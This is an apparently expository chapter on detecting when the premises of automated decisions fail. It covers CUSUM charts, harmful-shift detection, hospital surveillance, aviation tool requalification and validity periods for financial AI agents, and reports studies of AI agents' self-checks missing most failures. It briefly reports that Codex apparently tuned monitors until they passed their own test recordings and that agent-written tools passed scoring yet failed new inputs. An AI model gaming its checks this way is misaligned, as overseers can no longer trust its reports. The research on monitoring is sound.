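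When nobody can predict how the data will change, a monitor can use a guess and update it as observations arrive. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes such monitors. On three datasets, one of them from an AI system that writes clinical notes, they detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed guess and the same false-alarm level. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM without any examples of failure. Its monitors are trained on an AI agent's healthy runs and add up how surprising the agent's later behaviour is, although surprising behaviour can be harmless.

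### Harmful and harmless shifts

The auto-merge team could monitor the changes themselves, such as their length, their style and the files they affect. This would take less work than planting defects, but the monitor might raise a false alarm if the coding agents began to write longer comments while the tests worked as well as before. It might also miss a real problem if the agents copied the programmers' style but made subtler mistakes.

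Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the harm. Their method raises an alarm only when a machine-learning model's error rate, or another measure of loss, has risen by more than a tolerance its users chose in advance. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the original error rate and a lower one for the error rate after deployment. If the upper limit is 12% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds 17%.

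Ordinary confidence limits are unsuitable for continuous monitoring because they are valid only for a single look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Someone who recalculates them after every observation has many chances to be misled. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a limit designed to be wrong 10% of the time was soon wrong more often than that when checked continuously. Their method uses limits that hold at all times at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level however often someone looks.

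They tried the method on a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from clean images. They gave it images distorted in various ways and tolerated a rise in its error rate of up to 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although this is arguably the mildest of the distortions to a human eye. In another test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. How different the data look is therefore a poor guide to how much errors will increase.

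The method needs true answers for at least some cases, and later researchers have tried to do without them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from another model, then calibrates the alarm threshold to control false alarms. A lemma in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper about models that make predictions from tables of data, shows that the loss of accuracy depends on how many cases have moved into the region where the model makes mistakes. No statistic can measure this directly without true answers, which limits what such methods can achieve.

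The paper's partial remedy is to raise an alarm only when the data have shifted and the model's confidence has dropped. With this change, the monitor raised no alarm on 83% of harmless shifts, up from 50%, while its detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The trade-off is good if a model becomes less confident as its performance worsens, but if it remains confident when it is wrong, the confidence requirement will suppress the alarm.

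### Late and missing outcomes

Customers may take months to report a defect. If the team counts every merged change without a report as sound, the latest weeks will look best, for the same reason that Jeon's release gate passed when its cases had not run. The team could instead wait 90 days before scoring each change, but its chart would then be 90 days out of date.

*CGR-CUSUM* (2022) compares the two approaches on failures of surgical implants. A chart that scored each implant only after a year generally ran a year behind charts that updated continuously. However, the one-year chart signalled a problem at one hospital where the continuous charts did not. The one-year chart considered only whether an implant had failed within the year, not when. For lagging indicators in a safety case, Herd and Heinemann suggest that engineers may give old results less weight until new ones arrive, so that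 stale evidence does not dominate.

When true outcomes are scarce rather than late, a team can supplement them with estimates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's method in this way. Suppose an AI reviewer examines all 1,437 changes that the auto-merge server merges in a week and marks 1% as defective. Engineers then examine 200 of these, chosen at random. The AI reviewer had marked 1% of the 200, but the engineers find that 2% are defective. The estimate for the whole week is the AI reviewer's figure plus the correction:

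1% + (2% − 1%) = 2%, or about 29 defects

The estimate is right on average even if the AI reviewer is inaccurate, because the engineers' sample measures the reviewer's error. A more accurate reviewer makes the estimate less variable, so the alarm can sound sooner. The sample has to represent all the changes, because if the engineers examined only those that looked suspicious, the correction would be too large.

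Adding estimates to the true answers made detection modestly faster. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model harder questions from step 200, and its average error passed the tolerance at step 280. A monitor that used only true answers raised the alarm at about step 530, and one that also used estimates raised it at about step 500. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the tolerance at step 600. The same two kinds of monitor raised the alarm at about steps 800 and 760, and a monitor that used only estimates never raised it during the run.

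A team with no data on true outcomes may monitor something that seems related to them, such as whether a model's answers are consistent. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested such measures on 100-turn conversations in which a language model had to keep track of changing facts, such as warehouse stock. When the model's context contained the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. The consistency of its answers and the logical coherence of its reasoning fell far less, and the similarity between repeated replies rose. A model that has lost track of the stock can keep giving coherent answers based on the wrong figure.

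Neither these measures nor calibrated detectors, including CUSUM, gave an early warning that worked across models. In the long conversations, the measures that needed repeated replies were complete for only one of the three models. Şenol also found that these detectors can detect only a very large drop within a single conversation of 100 turns, so some of the failure came from the short record rather than the choice of measure.

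### False alarms from many monitors

A single rate can hide a failure in one situation, which is a reason to monitor several rates. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) give the example of a camera system that fails more often in heavy rain than in clear weather. They estimated a separate failure rate for each situation in a set of driving images and found weaknesses in detecting people that the overall rate had concealed.

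The auto-merge team's tests might miss 46% of planted defects in the payment code and 6% elsewhere. If a tenth of the planted defects are in the payment code, the overall miss rate is exactly 10% and the chart doesn't signal. A separate chart for the payment code would reach h = 3 after about eight planted defects, which takes about eight weeks at one a week.

Every extra monitor adds false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 50 independent premises, and each monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. The chance of at least one is:

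1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

On about 39% of days, someone will have to investigate at least one false alarm. The company can expect about 180 false alarms a year. If the premises share causes, such as a holiday that disturbs several rates together, the same number of alarms will fall on fewer days.

The simplest remedy is to make each monitor less prone to false alarms. To bring the chance of any false alarm back to about 1% a day, each monitor's false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.02% a day, a fiftieth of what it was. For a CUSUM chart, this means raising the threshold h by about log 50 ≈ 3.9. In the auto-merge example, detection would then take roughly 45 planted defects instead of 20.

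*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that some guarantees can't be met at any alarm threshold. A company might want to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false, below 5%. But if nothing ever changes and the average time to a false alarm is finite, anyone who waits for the first alarm and reports it will be wrong every time. A stricter threshold delays that alarm but leaves the false discovery rate at 100%.

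They propose limiting the error relative to the expected length of monitoring. With a limit of 0.001 a day, the false discovery rate is at most 3% when monitoring lasts 30 days on average, and at most 10% when it lasts 100. One of their methods also lowers the evidence required when several premises appear to change together. A premise that appears to change alone must still meet the strictest threshold, but if ten of the 50 appear to change together, each needs only a tenth of that evidence. This would help in cases like the arrival of coding agents, which pushed all three of the auto-merge team's figures past their limits at once.

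A company can also confirm an alarm before acting on it. After an alarm, the auto-merge team could plant 50 new defects and act only if the tests missed at least ten. This would dismiss about 98% of false alarms, but also about 4% of real rises in the miss rate to 30%. At ten planted defects a week, this would take five weeks, so the team would need to plant them faster or send changes to reviewers in the meantime.

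English hospitals have used CUSUM on a large scale since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that monitors deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. Its designers set the threshold to give each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports around 135 trusts, which makes about 16,500 charts, so chance alone should produce about 16 alerts a year. The system generated about 90 a year, so most of them probably had some other cause.

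That cause was not always poor care. Of 154 alerts that the national regulator pursued between 2011 and 2013, 22 resulted from errors in how hospitals had coded their records, and for another 20 the hospitals found an unusual mix of patients or nothing to improve. Hospitals found care they could improve in 106 cases, and in 38 they thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes. The study has no comparison group, and reviewers of patient notes at a hospital without an alert might also find something to improve.

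The regulator took a median of 15 weeks to send the hospital a letter after the threshold was crossed, and investigations that included a review of patient notes took a median of a year. Staff reviewed 3,856 sets of notes. The regulator pursued 79% of alerts when the hospital had no earlier alert for the same condition within a year, but only 44% when it had one. The files rarely record the reason. Hospitals with repeated alerts reported poor care less often, in 52% of cases against 75%, so the regulator may have been right to give them less attention. It may also have become used to repeated alerts.

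## How well AI agents check their own premises

In most of the examples so far, people decided which premises to watch. AI agents now write many of the programs that make automated decisions, and they could also write checks on those programs' premises, but this is still uncommon. *SoK* (2026), a review of the reusable skills that agents rely on, describes proactive detection of changes in a skill's surroundings as "largely absent from current systems".

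In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs together with checks on the programs' premises, then changed the environment and counted how many of the resulting failures the checks reported. In four of five domains, the main agent's checks missed more than half. The same agent could repair most of these failures once the researchers called it.

### Programs with built-in checks

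An agent in the study writes a program that acts without calling an AI model at each step. To improve the program, the agent runs it, studies its failures, revises the code and tests the result. A new version replaces the old one only if it performs the task better, so the process does not favour versions with good checks.

The programs worked in five domains:

| Domain | The program's task | One of the changes |
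|---|---|---|
| **Seaquest** | Rescue divers with a submarine in an arcade game | Divers swim away from the submarine. |
| **Kangaroo** | Climb through the levels of an arcade game | Climbing pauses at regular intervals. |
| **Craftax** | Survive and make progress in an open-ended game | A crafting table costs six pieces of wood instead of two. |
| **Service autoscaling** | Add and remove servers so that a simulated online service meets its targets | The processor reading gives the percentage idle instead of the percentage busy. |
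| **AppWorld** | Compile a daily report from simulated email, music and payment apps | The payment list swaps senders and receivers. |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the programs for the main results using the model GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, scored that model one point below GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model. Claude Opus 5.5 and five open models, whose weights anyone can download, repeated parts of the study.

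In the formats with checks, the agent had instructions to write down each condition that a rule relies on, such as what an action costs or how fast things move, and to attach a check to it. At every step, the check returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. The program raises an alarm in an episode (one game, or one day of the service or the apps) if a check has returned "contradicted" at least three times and more often than "confirmed". In AppWorld, one "contradicted" is enough. The instructions also included a warning that an assumption "that is never contradicted in a changed game tells you nothing".

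The researchers then froze each program and ran it for ten episodes under each change. They wrote nine of the changes themselves. Separate AI sessions wrote the rest without seeing the programs or their checks, so nobody could have aimed those changes at gaps in the checks. A program failed under a change if it kept less than half of its original performance:

average score after the change < ½ × average score before the change

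A program counted as failing if its average performance fell below half its earlier level. For example, one that used to rescue 3.6 divers per game would fail if its average fell below 1.8. A failure counted as missed if the checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes. Changing the failure threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 made little difference in the four domains where the checks did badly.

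### Most failures raised no alarm

Cao and colleagues gave the same records to two detectors from outside the program. The outcome rule is very simple. It raises an alarm when an episode's count of successes, such as rescues, falls below half of the program's usual average. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary episodes, including how often each kind of object moves or disappears, and raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range. It also sets a minimum for the number of successes where the program can observe them. For Codex's programs with checks, the results were:

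| Domain | Programs | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaquest** | 20 | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| **Kangaroo** | 6 | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| **Service autoscaling** | 4 | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| **AppWorld** | 4 | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| **Craftax** | 3 | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule works only if the program has a result it can check while it runs. An AppWorld program cannot check whether its report is correct, so the rule does not work there.

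Other models' checks did no better overall. In service autoscaling, checks from the six other models missed 65% of failures. In Seaquest, Codex's own checks missed 39% of failures under the researchers' changes and 59% under changes written by separate sessions, so the researchers had evidently not inflated the result by inventing unusually hard changes.

The exact percentages are uncertain because programs tend to fail together under the same few changes. Five of the 25 Seaquest changes caused 187 of the 295 failures of all the Codex programs, with or without checks. The researchers pooled every program with checks written under the standard instructions and allowed for this clustering. The 95% intervals for the share of failures that the checks missed were 40–83% in Seaquest, 8–100% in Kangaroo, 44–83% in service autoscaling and 73–93% in AppWorld. We can be confident that the checks miss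 more than half of failures only in AppWorld. The eight failures in Craftax are too few to show that checks work well there.

The AppWorld result also needed a second experiment because the researchers had chosen their definition of failure after seeing results, which makes it easier to find what one expects. The definition they had committed to in advance yielded no failures, and a second yielded only 18. They then chose a third, which counts a day as failed unless the whole report is correct. For the second experiment, they registered this third definition in advance and had Codex write 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures. This largely removes the worry about the definition, although the replication used the same 12 changes.

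A real app is unlikely to swap senders and receivers, but real services often return wrong data without an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. Eleven of them accepted at least one plausible mistake without reporting an error, for example by ignoring a filter with the wrong name. If such a service renamed a filter, a program that used the old name would keep receiving plausible but unfiltered data.

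### Alarms without failures

The programs' own checks also raised false alarms in 21% of ordinary Seaquest episodes, in which nothing had changed. A more sensitive threshold did not solve the problem. When a single contradiction could raise the alarm, provided contradictions still outnumbered confirmations, the checks missed 49% of failures. Without that comparison, they missed 11% but raised false alarms in 79% of ordinary episodes.

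The general monitor raised an alarm in only 3% of ordinary Seaquest episodes, but it could not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. When a change left a Seaquest program working, the monitor raised an alarm 69% of the time, compared with 11% for the outcome rule. For such harmless changes in the other domains, the monitor raised an alarm 58% of the time in Kangaroo and 52% in service autoscaling, while the outcome rule never did. The monitor was useless in Craftax, where it raised an alarm on 68% of ordinary days.

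The comparison favours the general monitor in two ways. It had 20 ordinary episodes to learn from, which the programs' own checks lacked. The researchers had also developed it on Seaquest, revising it after early versions missed 42% and 20% of failures in previous rounds of changes. They finalised it before the changes reported here and used it unmodified in the other domains, so its good results in service autoscaling are more persuasive than those in Seaquest. Where a program has access to its own outcome, the outcome rule is better because it misses few failures and rarely reacts to harmless changes.

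### The check that never gave a verdict

One Codex program for Seaquest shows how a correct check can miss a total failure. The program steers the submarine towards a visible diver and picks the diver up on contact. Its check on this rule reads, "Overlapping a visible diver adds one carried diver while below capacity." When the submarine touches the diver it is chasing, the check tests whether the number of divers on board has gone up. Without that contact, the check returns no verdict.

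Under one change, divers swim away when the submarine comes near. The submarine keeps chasing them but never touches one, so nothing contradicts the check. The program's checks on steering and oxygen still pass because neither has changed. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and the program raised no alarm in any of the ten episodes.

This is the vacuity problem from model checking, in a program that an AI agent wrote. The check's statement remained true, since touching a diver would still have added one to the submarine. But the program also relied on the premise that chasing a diver leads to touching one. That premise failed, and Codex had neither written it down nor checked it. The failure was easy to find in the program's records, where the number of divers on board had almost stopped changing. The general monitor raised an alarm in all ten episodes.

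Cao and colleagues tested whether gaps of this kind explained the misses in general. They kept each program fixed and added checks on more of the statistics in its records. Some of the additions were informative, meaning that they had separated changed from ordinary episodes in other programs under the same change. Others were unrelated to the change:

| Checks | Seaquest failures missed | Service autoscaling failures missed | Kangaroo failures missed |
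|---|---|---|---|
| **Own checks only** | 52% | 65% | 48% |
| **With unrelated statistics** | 50% | 63% | 48% |
| **With informative statistics** | 4% | 4% | 20% |

The program and its original checks were the same in every row, so the gain came from what the added checks examined. Choosing the informative statistics required knowing the change, which a real author would not know. Randomly chosen statistics also worked if there were enough of them. In Seaquest, the checks missed 51% of failures with one random statistic, 25% with eight and 4% with 32. But these statistics came from a list that the researchers had prepared for the general monitor, so the test shows that the records contained the evidence without showing that an agent would have found it.

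### Counting how often a check applies

A program can get much of the same benefit from its existing checks by recording how often each one is confirmed. In the fleeing-divers example, the pickup check was normally confirmed many times, but its count fell to zero after the change. The original alarm rule did not use this count because it reacted only to contradictions.

The researchers learned the normal range of each check's counts from 20 ordinary Seaquest episodes. A monitor that watched only the number of contradictions missed 61% of failures and raised alarms in 3% of ordinary episodes. When it also watched the number of confirmations, it missed 15% and raised alarms in 4%. Both results look better than they should because the researchers chose the best settings on the same data. With the settings fixed, the method missed 11% of failures in a new set of Seaquest programs, 18% in Kangaroo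 and 20% in Codex's service autoscaling programs. It missed 48% in the other six models' service autoscaling programs, so the method depends on having reasonably good checks.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* also tested fixed checks on AI agents' work. Recalculating the agent's stated total from the data it had received caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required request raised this to 96%. Neither version raised a false alarm in 63 healthy runs. As with Jeon's release gate, much of the improvement came from confirming that the expected work had happened at all.

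### Telling the author what the checks are for

Codex could recognise failure when asked, so an inability to do so does not explain the gaps in its checks. Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled records of its programs and asked whether the environment had changed. It answered yes for all 120 Seaquest episodes and all 24 AppWorld days on which a change had caused a failure, and no for every unchanged episode and day. It also distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones fairly well, judging a Seaquest program to be failing in 94% of the failing episodes and in 9% of those with a harmless change. Three open models recognised the change on only 62%, 50% and 10% of their failing AppWorld days.

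Codex could tell from the question that something might have changed, which made its task easier. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case, where a request relies on an outdated premise. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and someone then asks the model for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The model should object. Across this and two other kinds of question, the best model got 55.2% right, and models often accepted the outdated premise. The study covers memories of users rather than programs, and its models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

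Outside AppWorld, the standard instructions in the study of programs did not say that the program would run unattended or that a failed check would call the agent back. The researchers therefore added a paragraph to the instructions for 16 new Codex sessions in Seaquest, while 16 other sessions received the standard instructions. The paragraph explained that the game might change without notice, that only the program's own alarm could call the agent back for repairs, and that alarms in an unchanged game would waste a call. Sessions with the added paragraph missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% for the others, and raised alarms in 10% of ordinary episodes, compared with 6%.

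All 16 informed programs had a check on progress, such as a time limit for delivering the next six divers, while none of the 16 standard programs did. When the researchers ignored the progress checks, the informed programs missed 70% of failures, about the same as before, so Codex's checks on movement, pickup and oxygen had not improved. The auto-merge team's equivalent would be to keep the tests as they are and add an alarm for more than one escaped defect a week.

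That solution requires an outcome the program can see. In AppWorld the program can't see one, and Cao and colleagues predicted that informed checks would still miss at least half of the failures. But the share missed fell from 95% to 0%, with no alarms on ordinary days. The informed programs compared independent ways of getting the same information. For example, they checked whether a filtered list matched what they got by filtering the full list themselves, and whether each entry in a list matched its detailed record. An app that swaps senders and receivers in the list but not in the individual records would fail the second check. If both changed together, the two sources would agree and the comparison could miss the error.

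However, the informed programs were almost three times as long as the standard ones, and their reports were correct on 96% of ordinary days instead of 100%. The rate of zero is based on only eight changes that caused failures, and its 95% interval extends to 37%.

The paragraph did much less for the open models, which the researchers tested only in AppWorld:

| Model | Missed with standard instructions | Missed when told the purpose |
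|---|---|---|
| **Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol)** | 95% | 0% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 94% | 84% |
| **Mistral-Medium-3.5** | 51% | 87% |
| **gemma-4-31B** | 86% | 100% |

Mistral's 51% overstates its performance because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed, and so could not miss a failure.

Improving a program by its score is a poor substitute for stating the purpose. Over three generations of service autoscaling programs, the share of failures missed fell from 95% to 79% and then 64%, but most still went unreported. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found a similar gap when agents wrote tools for their own later use. During the session, a verifier scored the agents' answers but not the tools. When the researchers later tried the tools on new inputs, 215 of 222 failed on every input, although hand-written versions passed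 all the same tests. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and completed only about a third of their tasks, so the result may not apply to stronger agents.

### Why broad coverage produced constant alarms

Asking an agent to check more can reduce missed failures but make false alarms far more common. After Codex had finished a Seaquest program, Cao and colleagues asked it to write a separate monitor for the program. This monitor missed 25% of failures and raised an alarm in about 1% of ordinary episodes. They then told other Codex sessions to record every kind of object and the range of every number. Those monitors missed no failures, but they raised an alarm in 99.8% of ordinary episodes, so their alarms carried almost no information.

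The arithmetic of ranges makes this likely. Suppose a monitor records the highest and lowest value of a quantity in ten ordinary episodes. If the quantity varies at random, the eleventh value is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so the chance that it sets a new high or low is 2/11, or about 18%. With 20 independent quantities, the chance that at least one leaves its range is:

1 − (9/11)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

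In another version of the instructions, the researchers warned Codex about this and told it to keep only the ranges that also held in episodes it had set aside, and to finish only when at least four of those episodes raised no alarm. Every monitor passed its final test, on a median of six recorded episodes. But the monitors then raised an alarm in 99.6% of new ordinary episodes, and each monitor did so in at least 90%. A monitor with a 90% alarm rate would stay silent on all of six new episodes only about once in a million attempts. Codex had presumably adjusted the monitors until they passed on those particular recordings, so passing no longer showed how they would perform on new episodes.

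Checking more statistics need not cause many more alarms in ordinary runs. Adding every statistic from the general monitor to the programs' own checks raised these alarms only from 16% to 17% in service autoscaling and from 1% to 4% in Kangaroo. The general monitor learns its ranges from 20 episodes and discards those that fail in further episodes.

Another approach is to watch only the values that an agent's instructions rely on. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests this on skills, the written instructions that agents reuse for jobs such as installing software. The system lists the web addresses, versions and settings that a skill mentions, then uses a language model to decide which ones the skill relies on. For example, a version number matters in an installation command but not in a comment. Checking every value gave false alarms in 40% of cases. Checking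 only the values that mattered gave none in 599 cases and caught 76% of known changes. However, in 349 of the 599 cases nothing had changed except perhaps the document's formatting, so only the other 250 really test whether the system ignores harmless changes.

Showing Codex examples of failure helped a little. When it could study up to three recordings of its Seaquest program failing under other changes, the monitors it wrote missed 19% of failures under new changes, compared with 28% without the recordings. However, the researchers had rerun three sessions that crashed. If those sessions are counted as failures, as the researchers had committed to do, the improvement shrinks to 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

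### Repairing the failures that raised no alarm

A missed failure matters more if someone could have fixed it. Cao and colleagues had the agent that wrote each program run it in the changed environment, without telling the agent about the change. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include failures of programs without checks. Under the changes, the Seaquest programs kept 5% of their original performance before repair and 81% after.

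The Seaquest figure covers few kinds of problem, because three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures in the repair experiment. The researchers also excluded a change under which no program completed a rescue, because it might have made the task impossible. Failures that raised no alarm and that Codex then repaired made up 64% of the 107. This share would have been 47% if the excluded change had added 40 failures that Codex could not repair.

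Information about the failure mattered much more in Fan and colleagues' study. Their system repaired 78% of outdated skills in one round when the failed assumption was identified, but only 10% when the skill was just flagged as out of date. The results probably differ because Codex could run its program and detect the failure, whereas the skill repairs were rewrites of a document. An agent that can run experiments may need only a signal that something is wrong.

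Weaker models were less reliable at repair. In service autoscaling, Qwen3.8-27B first missed and then repaired 65% of failures, compared with only about 10% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B. Repairs can also do damage if the environment later returns to normal. In AppWorld, one of Codex's 58 repaired programs fell below half of its original performance once back in the original environment, compared with more than a fifth of the repaired programs from each of the three open models.

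### What a timely call is worth

To measure the cost of silence, the researchers pieced together ten-day deployments from their recordings. The environment changes before day 4, an alarm calls the agent at the end of the day, and the repaired program takes over the next morning. Each deployment allows one repair session. Its value is the total task success over the ten days, divided by what the original program would have achieved with no change. For deployments in which the change caused a failure, the values were:

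| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling | AppWorld, standard programs | AppWorld, informed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| **The program's own checks** | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| **The general monitor** | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| **A call on the day of the change** | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Three good days alone score 0.30, so a program that nobody repairs achieves little after the change. In AppWorld, a perfectly timed call loses only day 4 and scores 0.90. The informed programs' own checks did just as well.

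A perfect repairer would have raised the standard programs' value by only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service autoscaling if the programs' own checks had still determined when it was called. Replacing those checks with the general monitor raised the value by 0.35 and 0.28, respectively. Part of the Seaquest gain comes from the limit of one session per deployment. In 24 of the 61 deployments, a false alarm used up the session before anything had changed, and in another 22 the checks never triggered a call. If early false alarms had not used up the session, the programs' own checks would have reached 0.60, and the general monitor's advantage would have been 0.21 instead of 0.35.

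The general monitor's many alarms become a disadvantage if repair sessions are expensive. To measure this, Cao and colleagues included the service autoscaling deployments in which the change was harmless. Over all 48 changed deployments, the value was 0.74 with the own checks and 0.89 with the general monitor, which opened sessions in 42% and 83% of deployments. If each session costs as much as one full day of work, or a tenth of the deployment's value, the net values are:

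Own checks: 0.74 − 0.42 × 0.1 ≈ 0.70

General monitor: 0.89 − 0.83 × 0.1 ≈ 0.81

The general monitor keeps its advantage until a session takes up 3.7 days of work. Sessions took 42 minutes on average, so compute time alone would rarely erase that advantage, although a session that also needed a person's approval might. When the change was harmless, the general monitor's calls produced a small net loss of 0.04 with each session counted as one day of work. For a team that expects many harmless changes and few harmful ones, the break-even point would therefore be lower than 3.7 days.

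Using a language model as the monitor worked badly. GLM-5.2 was given summaries of ten ordinary days in service autoscaling, and then each new day's summary, and was asked whether the service had changed. In 57% of Codex's failing deployments, it flagged a change before the change had happened and used up the only session. The value was 0.55, well below the general monitor's.

A fixed schedule needs no monitor. In Seaquest, a session scheduled for day 5 gave a value of 0.77 when the change came before day 4, close to the general monitor's 0.81. When the change came before day 6, the session was too early to help and the value fell to 0.57, while the general monitor reached 0.84.

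## Expiry dates, change triggers and tests for retiring rules

Like a scheduled repair session, an expiry date on a rule takes effect whether or not a monitor has noticed a change. Teams need such dates for premises that nobody can watch continuously. The auto-merge team can count small changes automatically, but to learn whether short changes are still safer than long ones, its engineers would have to read hundreds of merged changes. They can do that only occasionally, so the team needs a revalidation trigger, which is a date or event after which someone must justify the rule again.

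### Calendar dates and events

The auto-merge team's premise record expires after six months or when the team starts using a new tool that writes code, whichever comes first. If the record had only the expiry date and the coding agents arrived two weeks after adoption, the rule would run for another 24 weeks with 27 defects escaping each week, or 648 in all. The event trigger would prompt a review on the day the agents arrived, but it covers only the events that someone thought to list. If the agents had come in an update to an editor that the programmers already used, perhaps nobody would have counted the update as a new tool.

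A calendar date catches changes that nobody foresaw, but it catches them late. If a premise fails at a random moment, it stays false for half the review interval on average. Shorter intervals reduce this delay but cost more. Let R be the hours that a review takes, C the hours lost per week while the premise is false, and F the average number of weeks between failures. With a review every T weeks, the average cost per week is roughly:

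R/T + CT/2F

This is lowest when T = √(2RF/C). Suppose a review takes 40 hours, each of the 27 defects that escape each week takes two hours to repair (54 hours a week), and a premise fails about once every two years. The best interval is about 12 weeks, with reviews and repairs together taking 6.5 hours a week, compared with 8.3 for a review every six months and 11 for one every four weeks. If event triggers caught three-quarters of the failures at once, scheduled reviews would need to catch only one failure every eight years, and the best interval would lengthen to 25 weeks. The formula assumes that a review always finds a false premise, and F is usually a guess.

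### Requalifying aviation tools

Aviation relies heavily on event triggers. DO-330, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, covers the software tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. A project may use a program to check that source code follows a coding standard, for example, but first it has to qualify the program, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that job. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the standard, describes three cases for a tool that someone has already qualified:

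| Case | What the project has to do |
|---|---|
| **The tool is unchanged** | Confirm that the version, data, operational requirements and environment are the same, and that the new use does not call for a stricter level of qualification. |
| **Only the environment has changed**, such as the workstation | Analyse the impact. This can be limited to showing that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the one where it runs, and to reviewing the user's own checks of the tool. |
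| **The tool has changed** | Analyse the impact and identify which checks to repeat. |

The second case saves a lot of work, because the user can handle a new workstation without involving the tool's developer. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, has the same two triggers for tools that projects qualified under an older standard. A change to the tool or its environment calls for an impact analysis.

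These triggers would not have helped the auto-merge team. When the coding agents arrived, the code that the tests received changed, but the tests were still the same version on the same server, so they would have met the criteria for an unchanged tool. The team would have noticed the change only if the tests' operational requirements had stated that people wrote the code.

Pothon also says that a project qualifies a tool only for use on a specific system, so the next project must qualify it again, although it can reuse much of the evidence. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises the standard's approach to a changed environment as "the default is invalidation", with the burden of proof on the applicant. This fairly describes a move to a new project. Within a project, however, the three cases include no date on which a qualification lapses by itself, so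 someone still has to notice the change. Zietsman uses the comparison to support his own framework, in which a document that governs an AI agent would state which events end its validity, the maximum interval between reviews and who must start one.

### Validity periods for financial AI agents

In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose combining expiry dates with change triggers for AI agents at banks. Each deployed agent would have a profile, which is a claim that it works reliably within four limits: its degree of autonomy, the setting it works in, the kinds of action it may take and the controls around it. The profile includes, in machine-readable form, a validity period and a list of changes that would invalidate it. It lapses at the end of the period or after a material change, whichever comes first.

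Changes that would normally void a profile include moving the agent to a new setting, letting it take a more consequential kind of action, removing a critical control, and switching to a new model that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. For example, an agent that closes low-risk fraud alerts would need a new profile if the bank let it start blocking customers' cards. Other changes require only partial retesting or no action.

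The bank makes most of the listed changes itself, so a program can detect many of them by comparing the agent's current settings with the recorded ones. A new type of fraud alters none of those settings. If the bank's monitoring misses it, only the end of the validity period will prompt a review.

Many agents at large banks run on shared platforms, and a material change to a platform would void the profile of every agent on it. Hsu and colleagues therefore want platforms to track which components depend on which, so that an update to one component voids only the profiles that rely on it.

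### Valid until challenged, or invalid until shown valid

Triggers also differ in what happens if nobody responds. A rule that is "valid until challenged" stays in force until someone shows that a premise has failed, while one that is "invalid until shown valid" lapses unless someone shows that its premises still hold. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues suggest the second option, automatically revoking a profile every N days unless someone reasserts or revalidates it.

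Staff can reassert a profile by signing it, without gathering the fresh evidence that revalidation requires. The Bank of New York (BNY) has more than 125 live AI use cases on its platform. If each needed renewal every 90 days, the bank would face about 500 renewals a year, or two every working day. With that workload, staff might well start signing without checking the profiles, and a recent renewal date would no longer show that the evidence was recent.

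The safer default depends on what the rule does. The auto-merge rule is a permission, so if it lapses, changes go back to reviewers, which is slow but cautious. A rule that stops an agent from deleting files is a protection, and letting it lapse through neglect would leave the files exposed. A team could therefore let permissions expire automatically and keep protections until someone makes the case for removing them, although the protections would then accumulate.

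### Changes that do not mention the premise

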